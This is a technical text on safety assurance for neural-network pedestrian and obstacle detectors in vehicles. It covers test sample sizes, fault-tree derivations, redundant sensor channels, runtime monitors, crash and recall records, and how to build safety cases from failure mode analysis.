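Video frames are not independent trials, because a person who is in view for four seconds appears in 40 nearly identical frames. If the detector finds 75 people in all 3,000 of their frames, the test contains only 75 encounters. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 4% on the miss rate, not the 0.1% it would give for 3,000 independent trials. Even encounters can be too similar, since fifty runs past the same dummy on the same track test little more than one situation.

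Retraining complicates the count further because it changes the weights, and the new version may miss people the old one found. Strictly speaking, the team has to restart the count after every change.

### From a fault tree to a miss rate per image

Tests need a target, and engineers can derive one from the safety requirements of the whole vehicle. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* does this for an aircraft that is taxiing. A camera looks for "No Entry" signs, and the system warns the crew when they approach one. The derivation has four steps:

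1. A hazard assessment rates a faulty or missing warning as minor and allows it at most once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree divides this allowance among the components. The sign detector, including the software that combines its results, may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or one in 5,000.
3. The detector has 12 images in which to find the sign. This number depends on the taxiing speed (up to 30 knots), the aircraft's braking power, the pilot's reaction time and the detector's range of 85 metres. The software confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six of the 12 images.
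4. The warning therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more images. With a miss rate *p* per image and independent misses, the probability is the sum of C(12, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ for *k* from 7 to 12, where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 12 images.

This sum reaches the target at *p* = 0.124. The paper sets the requirement at 0.1, where the sum is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The detector is therefore allowed to miss a sign in one image out of ten, even though the system may miss only one sign in 5,000.

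The highest allowable miss rate per image also depends on how many detections are required for confirmation. It is about 0.087 if seven are required and about 0.177 if five are, but requiring only five would make false detections more likely to cause false warnings. The paper leaves false detections to later work.

The calculation assumes that misses are independent, which the paper acknowledges is not true of successive video images. Suppose one sign in ten is faded, and the detector misses faded signs in every image but always finds the others. Its miss rate per image is 0.1, as required, but it fails at 10% of signs, 500 times the target.

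The paper argues that random misses are a middle case between perfect and completely wrong behaviour, so a detector that meets the requirements also meets the safety target. The faded signs show that meeting the per-image requirement is not enough. Tests that follow the paper would still expose this problem, because it also sets a requirement per taxi operation and calls for all the requirements to be verified on real image sequences, without using the formula.

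For the test set, the paper uses a general inequality for the number of independent images:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

Here ε is the tolerated error in the measured rate and δ is the probability of exceeding it. With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, the result is 26,393 images. Testing the per-taxi-operation requirement directly at 95% confidence would take 15,000 (3/0.0002) independent approaches without a failure. That is fewer approaches than images, but each approach is a whole image sequence with a different sign or in different conditions.

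### The Bremen method

Researchers at the University of Bremen have looked for a way to estimate error rates that also takes the inside of the network into account. Their case is a freight train without a driver or other crew, which has to detect obstacles on open track. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a test with these steps:

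1. Analyse the trained network mathematically and divide the possible images into classes. Roughly, two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without changing the network's output. Some classes contain only correct results and others only errors of one kind, such as missed obstacles.
2. Draw images at random until the batch contains at least one from every known class.
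3. Repeat this for *w* batches and calculate the share of missed obstacles in each. If the average is *m* and the standard deviation is *s*, the upper limit is *m* + *ts*/√*w*, where *t* comes from a standard statistical table and depends on the confidence level and the number of batches.
4. Estimate how common a class that nobody has discovered could be, assume that the network misses every obstacle in it, and add this share to the estimated error rate.

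Filling a batch means finding every rare class of error, and the last few classes take the longest to find. If there are *k* such classes, each with probability *p*, finding them all takes (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*)/*p* images on average. Peleska and colleagues illustrate the method with ten types of obstacle, at most two of which appear together. They assume 330 classes of errors, each with a probability of about 0.00012, so the formula gives about 53,000 images for one batch.

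These numbers are fictitious, because in 2023 there was no public collection of images of railway obstacles. The method also requires a random sample of the obstacles that trains will meet, which staged photographs of cars and cows on a track do not provide.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) presents the classes as an alternative to plain random sampling, which needs too many images when error rates are very low. The classes show whether a test has covered the network's known kinds of behaviour, but limiting the possible share of unknown classes still takes many images. If *n* random images contain nothing from an unknown class, that class can still make up to about 3/*n* of all images. Showing that unknown classes account for less than one image in ten million would therefore take 30 million images.

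### Two channels instead of one

Suppose a car is allowed to overlook a pedestrian in its path in at most one of 20 million encounters, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. By the rule above, a team would need 60 million encounters without a miss, which is 3/(5 × 10⁻⁸). At two encounters an hour, that takes 30 million hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving eight hours a day would need about ten years, and the team could not change the detector in that time.

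A car could add a second channel, such as a radar with its own software, that misses one person in a thousand, and brake if either channel reports a person. If the two channels fail independently, the first can miss one person in 20,000 and the combined miss rate is still 5 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁸. Showing that the first channel achieves its rate takes only 60,000 encounters without a miss, and 3,000 are enough for the second.

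The benefit of a second channel depends on how well it detects the people the first one misses. These people may be unusually hard to detect, such as a child half hidden behind a parked car.

| Share of the first channel's misses that the second also misses | Joint misses per encounter | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Equal |
| 1% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 times |
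| 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 times |
| 100% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 times |

An overlap of 1% would make the system miss people ten times as often as the target allows, and testing the two channels separately would not reveal it. To show that the overlap is no more than 0.1%, the team would need 3,000 people whom the first channel missed and the second found. The first channel misses one person in 20,000 encounters, so collecting these cases would take 60 million encounters, as many as testing the whole system directly.

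Engineers can save time by testing both channels on deliberately difficult scenes. Any shared misses there would refute independence. Finding none would be some evidence for independence, but it would not give the rate of shared misses in traffic, because the scenes are not a random sample.

Gleirscher and colleagues use much more redundancy in their design for the freight train, which has three modules with two camera channels each. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. The train brakes unless all the modules agree that the track is clear. If each channel independently misses 4% of obstacles, a module misses 0.04², or 0.16%, and all three modules together miss 0.0016³, or about 4 in a billion. If an obstacle or a badly degraded image occurs twice a day, the rate of dangerous misses is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 300 times lower than the target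 of 10⁻⁷.

But this result holds only if all six channels fail independently. At two obstacles a day, the target allows the system to miss only 1.2 in a million. If one obstacle in 100,000 is invisible to all six cameras, perhaps because it has the same colour as the ballast, the system misses about eight times as many obstacles as the target allows, however good the channels are otherwise.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test for whether the channels' errors are independent. For each image, software determines which pixels were decisive for each channel. If the two sets of pixels are statistically independent, they conclude that the errors are too. This does not follow, because one channel may rely on a person's legs and the other on the head, and both may fail when the person wears dark clothes at dusk. A more direct test would count how often both channels miss the same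 obstacle, though it would face the difficulty about numbers described above.

They name bad weather as the remaining common cause. They expect at least one channel to detect that its images show only fog or noise and to stop the train, but they report no measured rate.

Redundancy of this kind also increases false alarms. Peleska and colleagues assume a false alarm rate of about 2% in their example. If each of six independent channels raises a false alarm in 2% of images, at least one does so in 11% of images (1 − 0.98⁶). An unnecessary stop delays a train, but a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind. A car would therefore have to filter the alarms over several images, which can also delay or suppress correct detections.

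### Monitors that work during the drive

A runtime monitor checks a network while the vehicle is moving. If something looks wrong, the monitor can slow the vehicle, switch to a simpler system or alert a person.

| Check | How it works | Example it can catch | Example it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Several versions of the network process the same image, and software compares their scores | A person who scores 0.7 in one version and 0.3 in another | A person who gets a low score from every version |
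| Novelty | A second network measures how far the image departs from the training data | A person lying in the road | A person missed in a scene that looks ordinary |
| Plausibility | Rules limit the size, position and movement of objects | A person who vanishes between two frames | A person whom the detector never found |
| Comparison | Software compares networks with different sensors or designs | A person found by the laser scanner but not by the camera | A person missed by both |

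Every monitor has two error rates, the share of failures it misses and the share of normal inputs that trigger a false alarm. A stricter threshold lowers one and raises the other. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured both for novelty checks on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. With the threshold set so that 5% of familiar images caused a false alarm, a check based on softmax confidence missed 51% of unfamiliar images, and one based on the raw scores missed 33%. Street scenes are a different task, but at ten images per second, a 5% false alarm rate would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour.

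Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when real failures are rare. Suppose a detector overlooks one person in 100,000, and a monitor catches 90% of these cases but also raises an alarm in 1% of normal encounters. Over 100,000 encounters, the monitor will raise about one correct alarm and 1,000 false ones. It still makes dangerous misses ten times rarer, but its response has to be mild, such as easing off the accelerator, because a thousand emergency stops would probably cause more harm than one missed person. The detection rating in an FMEA does not account for the harm from false alarms.

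The 90% figure also has to hold for the detector's own misses. A monitor that catches 90% of failures in a test with artificial noise may catch very few of the cases where the detector misses a person in a dark coat, because it classifies those images as normal. The same requirement applies to any other second channel.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of two monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. One monitor compares the outputs of a camera network and a laser-scanner network. To avoid alarms about distant objects, it considers only objects within a zone around the car. The zone's size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. The researchers fixed a poster of a car to a box on the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the laser-scanner network assigned it no class. When the box entered the zone, the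 monitor triggered an emergency stop.

Stopping for a box in the road is sensible, but when two networks disagree, the monitor cannot identify which one is wrong. Outvoting a faulty network takes at least three networks, as in the traffic sign system with three weighted classifiers. The trial also does not show how often the two networks disagree about harmless things in normal traffic.

The other monitor checks camera images for novelty. When a person lay on the ground in front of the car, a posture missing from the training data, the monitor flagged the scene, stopped the car and saved the recording. After the researchers retrained the perception network with this recording, the network recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. The normal driving function then handled the braking.

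This is a useful way to collect rare cases, but recognising the same scene again is an easy test. Aslam and colleagues describe the trials as qualitative and report no detection or false-alarm rates. Their design can also switch to a simpler perception system without machine learning, but they have not yet tested this switch in the car.

### Crash investigations

Road records show what happens when every layer of protection fails at once. They rarely give a failure rate, but some identify a failure mode.

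The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the sensors on Uber's test car first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, so this was not a missed detection. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and lost her earlier path each time. According to the NTSB, it never classified her as a pedestrian. Molloy and McDermid wrongly state that it did so 1.2 seconds before the impact. At that moment the system detected the danger of a collision, but it then delayed braking for one second, as its developers had intended, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

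The official account therefore supports two failure modes: an object classification that was wrong and kept changing, and a wrong forecast. It also includes a cause in the specification, because the design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. An analysis of the network alone would have covered only some of these factors.

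In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise stated in its recall report that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and therefore tried to leave the traffic lane. In an investigation commissioned by Cruise, engineers from the consulting firm Exponent found that the woman's legs remained visible to a side camera, but that the software detected them only briefly and then neither classified nor tracked them.

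The record thus indicates that the software misclassified the impact and that the car's picture of its surroundings omitted a person. Either error alone might have been harmless. If the picture had included the person under the car, the car could have stayed where it was even after a side impact. An ordinary FMEA could overlook this combination.

### Recalls and what they leave out

US recalls and investigations are more numerous, but most of their descriptions stop at the behaviour of the vehicle.

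| Case | Official description | Failure mode it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo recall, May 2025, 1,212 vehicles | Risk of hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | None for a network, since a missed barrier and a planning error both fit |
| Zoox recall, May 2025, 270 vehicles | The software could wrongly predict another car's movement | A wrong forecast |
| Waymo recall, December 2025, 3,067 vehicles | The cars could drive past stopped school buses | None for a network |
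| NHTSA investigation of Waymo, January 2026 | A car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school | None |

The Zoox recall, which followed a collision in Las Vegas, is the only one of the four that points to motion prediction. The public description does not show whether the error came from a recurrent network, another learned model or the positions that the predictor received. In the January 2026 case, NHTSA began examining whether the car had been cautious enough near a school. A car can hit a child there even if its detector finds the child in the first possible frame. The complaints that Freightliner trucks brake when nothing is in the way suggest a false detection, but do not show which sensor or program produced it.

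Records of this kind cannot supply an occurrence rating for three reasons. They don't count the encounters that went well, so the number of trials is unknown. They also leave out most failures, because a missed frame that later software masks never leads to a complaint. Finally, the number of recalled vehicles shows how many cars run the same software, not how many have failed. Every copy of the software has the same weaknesses, so one collision can lead to a recall of thousands of cars.

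A crash-free record is also limited evidence of safety. A fleet would have to drive about 2.7 million hours without a pedestrian crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate of such crashes is no higher than Richter and colleagues' figure of 1.13 per million vehicle hours. If only a tenth of those hours were at night, the upper limit on the night-time rate would be ten times as high. The record would also reflect the whole vehicle, including its radar, tracking software and any human supervisor, so the detector could be missing far more people than the crash figures suggest.

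## Failure mode analysis as evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers use it to combine results such as crash-free records, test scores and FMEA worksheets, because none of these alone shows that a detector is safe enough. In the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle, as Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, a team starts this argument before preparing data or training a network.

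### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. For example, one of SMIRK's requirements leads to the claim that the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Evidence is a result that bears on a claim, such as a test report. An argument is the explanation of why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the claim. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) also describes side claims, which are the argument's assumptions, such as that the test used the same camera as the car.

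A defeater is a reason to doubt one of these parts. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types:

- **Rebutting:** a reason to think the claim is false. The car fails to brake for a dummy on a test track.
- **Undermining:** a reason to distrust the evidence. Annotators overlooked some of the people in the test images.
- **Undercutting:** a reason why the claim doesn't follow, even if the evidence is correct. The test images include no scenes at dusk.

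People who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that they are right, so *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes searching for defeaters a regular part of the work. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case is incomplete until the team has refuted every defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. A failure mode analysis is a good place to look for defeaters, since every row of the worksheet describes a way the component can fail.

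### A small argument for the braking detector

Suppose the top claim is that detection errors cause the car to hit at most one in a million pedestrians who step into its path. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 50 km/h could miss a person who appeared 30 metres ahead in up to six frames and still avoid hitting them. For that situation, the top claim depends on four smaller claims.

| Claim | From the failure mode analysis | Other evidence | Possible defeater |
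|---|---|---|---|
| The argument covers every detector error that can prevent braking | The list of failure modes, such as missing, late and misplaced boxes | Simulated crashes, checked for errors that are not on the list | Two harmless errors combine into a dangerous one |
| The car stops in time after up to six frames without a usable box | The effects of a missing box on the tracking and braking software | Braking tests | On a wet road, the car can afford only two |
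| At most one person in a million gets no usable box for seven frames in a row | The causes, such as dark clothes at dusk, which show what to test separately | Sequences of misses in randomly chosen recordings | The team recorded only in summer |
| The radar, chip and brakes work as designed | The rows on hardware faults, such as a flipped memory bit | The ISO 26262 evidence for these parts | An overloaded chip delays the boxes |

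None of these claims relies on a severity, occurrence or detection rating. If a risk priority number falls from 480 to 120 after the team adds dusk images, the drop reflects an expected improvement, but the third claim needs a measured rate. Ghost braking needs its own claims and limit.

### ISCaP: from crashes to missed frames

Many safety cases do not link claims about the vehicle to claims about its detector. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) contains a sample claim that a vehicle crashes at most 89 times per million miles, and another that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) points out that the template does not show how the second number affects the first. ISO/PAS 8800 does not fill this gap either, because, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated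 driving*, the standard assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into performance requirements for the AI component.

Salay and colleagues' answer is ISCaP, the Integration Safety Case for Perception. It derives each limit mathematically from the ones below it, so engineers generalise from data only at the lowest level. The argument has five steps:

1. **Limit the crashes.** The top claim limits the probability that errors in one perception task cause a crash, assuming that all other components work as designed.
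2. **Divide the limit among dangerous situations.** Each situation, such as a stopped car ahead, gets a share of the total. One share is for situations that nobody has listed.
3. **Split each share into three factors.** These are the probability of the situation, the probability of a dangerous error pattern in it, and the probability that the pattern leads to a crash. A further claim states that no perception-related crash happens in this situation without the pattern, and this is where FMEA and fault trees supply evidence.
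4. **Separate the conditions that affect perception.** The error pattern may be more likely in rain or in crowded scenes, so engineers estimate its probability separately for each condition and weight it by how common the condition is. A guideword method for computer vision, CV-HAZOP, helps them find the conditions.
5. **Convert patterns into errors per frame.** A formula links the probability of, say, 14 missed frames to the miss rate in a single frame, which the team can measure.

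The case study applies this to PointPillars, a network that finds objects in laser-scanner data. A car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. The shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The tracking software keeps an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. Salay and colleagues measured the miss rate on KITTI, a collection of street scenes from Karlsruhe, and classed a scene as crowded if it had more than ten objects within 40 metres.

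| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate, 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
| Upper limit on the share of such scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Multiplying the last two rows and adding the results gives about one dangerous pattern in 10,000 approaches. With a stopped car at every junction and a junction every 500 metres, this is about one crash every 5,000 kilometres. The paper expresses the same result as a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

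No carmaker could accept such a crash rate, but it is an upper limit rather than an estimate. It assumes that every junction has a stopped car and that every run with 14 or more misses ends in a crash. Nearly 90% of it comes from crowded scenes. The detector missed cars slightly less often in these scenes, but the team tested only 67 crowded frames, which leaves the miss rate very uncertain. If the team had measured the same 4.5% on 1,479 crowded frames, the overall limit would be almost nine times lower with no change to the detector. A team can therefore use ISCaP to find where more testing would help most.

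The calculation is not cautious in every respect. The detector missed the car in only three of the 67 crowded frames, too few to justify the approximation Salay and colleagues used. An exact calculation puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 15% instead of 11%, which would raise the crash limit more than tenfold.

The formula also assumes that misses are independent, but Salay and colleagues consider this assumption wrong for unusual cars. If there is one stopped car in a thousand that the detector never finds, these cars alone cause ten times as many dangerous patterns as the study calculated.

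### Tracing lane-centering hazards to a model

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, applies a similar approach to a function that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. The car travels at 31 m/s (112 km/h) on a US highway, and a network finds the lane markings in camera images.

| Level | Requirement |
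|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car leaves its safe area with a probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The position error exceeds 0.66 metres for at most 143 frames in a row, and software fills in missing markings for at most 0.94 seconds |
| Lane detector | Limits on position errors, false markings, missed markings and long gaps |
| Trained model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 and an average squared position error below 0.66 |

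The third level covers the failure modes. Missed markings, false markings and markings that appear too close to the car can shift the calculated centre of the lane, but a false marking further away is less dangerous.

The chain is convincing where its numbers come from geometry. A 1.8-metre-wide car in a 3.7-metre-wide lane has 0.95 metres on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres still leaves it in its lane. The step to the accuracy requirement is much weaker. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that the probability of an error grows by 5% with each frame, and they require the probability of 143 errors in a row to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They conclude that at most 2.7% of frames may be wrong, so accuracy must be at least 0.973. They leave the full derivation to later work. Multiplying the 143 growing probabilities reproduces their figure, but in that calculation the probability of an error exceeds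 1 after about 75 frames, which is impossible.

They then relax the required accuracy to 0.889, which allows four times as many errors. They justify this with protections elsewhere in the system and with validation results, but give no calculation. The limits on recall and precision are still based on the stricter figure. At a higher level, they allocate failure probabilities using Richter and colleagues' data, in which the rate for pedestrian detection may be thousands of times too low. An average squared error below 0.66 also allows individual errors well above 0.66 metres.

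Traceability lets a reviewer find the weak steps in how the requirements were derived, though it does not make the requirements correct. The reviewer could not find those steps if the team had only stated a required accuracy of 0.889. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, found little earlier work that tries to connect the levels systematically.

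### Arguing from reliability

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks et al., 2020) bases its safety argument on the network's overall error rate instead of on individual hazards. This rate is the probability that the network gives a wrong answer to a randomly chosen input. Development work gives an assessor some initial confidence that the probability is low, and operation without failures increases that confidence.

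They combine the two with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial opinion, and the method assumes the worst case that fits it. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵, and the requirement is 10⁻⁴. The worst case puts 90% of the belief at exactly 10⁻⁵ and the other 10% just above 10⁻⁴. After *n* correct answers, the confidence that the network meets the requirement is at least

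0.9(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ].

This confidence reaches 95% after about 8,300 correct answers. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 33,000, slightly more than the 30,000 that the rule of three requires with no initial opinion. Fewer tests are therefore enough only because of the initial opinion, which needs strong evidence of its own.

Zhao and colleagues suggest formal verification as one source of evidence. A program proves that the network's answer stays the same within a small distance of each checked input. If these answers are right and inputs are spread evenly, errors can occur only in the part of the input space that the proofs do not cover. The paper illustrates this with inputs on a line. For images with millions of pixel values, the proven regions would cover almost none of the possible inputs, so this evidence could hardly justify a confidence of 90%.

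A reliability argument has the advantage of including failures whose causes no one has listed. Failure mode analysis contributes less to it, mainly by determining which wrong answers count as dangerous. But a single error rate doesn't show whether the errors come in a row or affect the same people.

### Arguing from safety concerns

A team can also organise its safety case around known weaknesses of neural networks. Borg and colleagues describe how Schwalbe and colleagues did this for pedestrian detection, to argue that the risk from functional insufficiencies is low enough. One branch of such an argument might address poor labels, with a second round of annotation as evidence, and another might address brittleness.

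This makes good use of the catalogues of safety concerns, but a team will find it hard to tell when it has done enough about each one. For example, it might halve the number of wrong labels by adding a second annotator and still not know how many collisions this prevents. Willers and colleagues, who published one of the catalogues, regard this as an open question. The concerns are therefore more useful as a checklist of defeaters for an argument like ISCaP's, which has a numerical limit.

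### Work products in BSI's traffic-sign example

ISO/PAS 8800 requires teams to produce particular documents and results, called work products. In work for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins shows how these work products support a claim about a stop-sign detector.

| Work product | Content in the example | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Limits on missed, false and misplaced signs | The requirements address the vehicle's hazards |
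| Requirements for the model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, across set levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage | A model that meets them also meets the safety requirements |
| Dataset requirements and checks | About 52,000 images from Germany, checked for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness | The data are suitable |
| Development log | Reasons for choosing the network and for balancing missed against false signs | The team had good reasons for its design choices |
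| Verification report | Results on images collected by people outside the development team | The chosen model meets its requirements |

Teams also have to report known insufficiencies, and the conditions in which they occur, to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. The results of a failure mode analysis can therefore lead to changes in the vehicle's design. If the detector fails in dense fog, for instance, those engineers can prevent the function from operating in dense fog.

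The example leaves several defeaters to resolve. Under the safety requirement, the detector must find signs in 95% of frames. A mean average precision of 0.90 does not by itself show this, because the score combines missed, false and misplaced signs. Hawkins asks for a justification of the step from score to requirement but does not provide one. The requirement on false signs appears to allow them in up to 1% of frames, or one frame every ten seconds at ten frames per second.

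The dataset also has to include every viable combination of the six conditions. Their levels give 1,728 combinations, so even one image of each combination for each of the 43 types of sign would take about 74,000 images. Some combinations may not be viable, and the team merged rare types of sign, but the dataset still looks small for this requirement.

In the fog test, the model maintained its score up to an artificial haze level of 0.5. The team wants to show that the detector copes with fog at least as well as a competent driver, so it would also have to establish what real fog conditions that level corresponds to and how well drivers see in them. Hawkins presents the example as one pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times.

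### From mitigated failure modes to a safe component

Dealing with every row of the worksheet does not show that the detector is safe. The list may be incomplete, and even if it is complete, small risks add up. If 200 causes each lead to one collision in 100 million encounters, together they lead to two collisions per million encounters, twice the limit in the short argument above.

The best reply is to replace the claim that every row is mitigated with a risk budget that includes a share for unlisted causes. Salay and colleagues suggest basing this share on NHTSA's list of situations that precede crashes, which covers all but 0.6% of reported light-vehicle crashes. However, those crashes mostly involve human drivers, who make different mistakes from automated systems. The list also ends at the crash, so it would not include the Cruise taxi dragging a pedestrian afterwards.

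Testing on randomly chosen recordings strengthens the reply, because it counts all misses, whatever their cause. If a new cause turns up on the road, the team adds it to the worksheet and checks whether the total is still within the budget. These additions let the argument support a limited claim about risk, which a list of mitigated failure modes cannot do alone.

### From test results to road performance

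A detector can meet its target in tests but miss it on the road because the test data differ from road conditions. The ISCaP case study uses images of clear summer days in one small city, and the BSI example uses German images for a detector meant for British roads. The team in the BSI example removed signs that do not exist in Britain and judged the different camera comparable, but it might have overlooked other differences.

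A team can answer this objection in part by limiting the claim to the tested conditions and updating the argument with data from the road. In the ISCaP case study, crowded scenes made up at most 4.3% of driving. If data from cars in use showed a true share of 20%, the team could put that figure into the formula, and the crash limit would rise about fourfold without any new test of the detector. Zhao and colleagues describe starting with operational restrictions and relaxing them as confidence grows.

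Field monitoring is also likely to underestimate a detector's miss rate. When the detector finds a person only at 15 metres, engineers can go back through the recording and count the earlier misses. But if it never finds the person, the recording may look like an empty road unless the radar detects them, the driver brakes or the car hits them. To correct for this, a team can have people annotate a random sample of recordings, including those in which nothing seemed to happen.

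### From one model version to the next

Retraining may improve a network's average performance and still create new dangers. Suppose the old version misses 100 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 80. The new version may detect 60 of the people the old one missed but miss 40 whom the old one detected. If most of these 40 use wheelchairs, the new version has a weakness that the old safety case did not cover.

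Salay and colleagues point out that ISCaP's structure and test sets depend on the task, so after retraining, a team only has to remeasure the error rates per frame and recalculate the limits above them in the structure. That is a good reason to use such a structure, but a retrained network may also fail in new patterns or conditions.

| Part of the argument | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Dangerous situations and affordable misses | Keep, if the tracking and braking software is unchanged |
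| How common dusk, rain and crowds are | Keep, if the ODD is unchanged |
| Miss rates per frame | Measure again for every condition |
| Link between single misses and sequences | Check again, since misses may cluster differently |
| Causes in the FMEA worksheet | Review, starting with people whom only the new version misses |
| Failure-free driving with the old version | Do not count it as if the new version had done it |

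The last row matters most for the reliability argument, which in its basic form assumes a fixed network in an unchanging environment. Zhao and colleagues cite an extension for systems that change, but the team would still have to justify how far the old version's record applies to the new one. Reusing test images can also inflate a version's score. If a team tries 20 versions on the same images and keeps the one with the best score, part of its lead may be luck, so the final test should use images that weren't used to choose it.

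Shahbeigi and colleagues hold that any failure testers can reproduce during validation invalidates the earlier assumptions, and that the team must then repeat the safety process.

A team also needs to know when to reopen the argument. SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS, the York method, to produce 34 pieces of safety evidence, but AMLAS focuses on development, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025). *Defeater Cards* (2026) suggests recording the assumptions behind each defeater so that the team can reassess it when the context changes. If engineers dismissed a doubt about scooter riders because the city had no scooters, they should reconsider it when a scooter rental company arrives.

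### Evidence that depends on generated data

If a GAN made some of the training or test images, the safety case needs additional claims about those images:

- **Content:** the people in each image still match the labels.
- **Behaviour:** the detector makes much the same errors on generated images as on real images of the same scenes.
- **Independence:** the GAN did not learn from the real test images, and its artificial patterns do not appear in both the training and test sets.
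- **Use in calculations:** the team does not treat generated images as a random sample of traffic when it estimates a miss rate.
- **Version:** the team knows which version of the GAN made each image, and repeats the checks when it retrains the GAN.

The first two claims are essential for test data. They matter less for training data if the finished detector performs well on enough real images, because those tests then support the top claim. In the BSI example, the team used generative AI to add rain and glare, then inspected a random sample of the images. If 300 sampled images contained no errors, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1% on the share of wrong images. Inspection supports the claim about content but not the one about behaviour, because people cannot see which details affect the detector.

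Generated data also support some claims better than others. Borg and colleagues found that training on simulated images particularly limits the validity of negative examples (images without pedestrians). A simulator contains only the objects its developers modelled, while real streets also contain statues, shop dummies and advertising figures. A GAN that changes the light in simulated images does not reliably add these objects, so the claim about ghost braking needs real recordings of empty roads.
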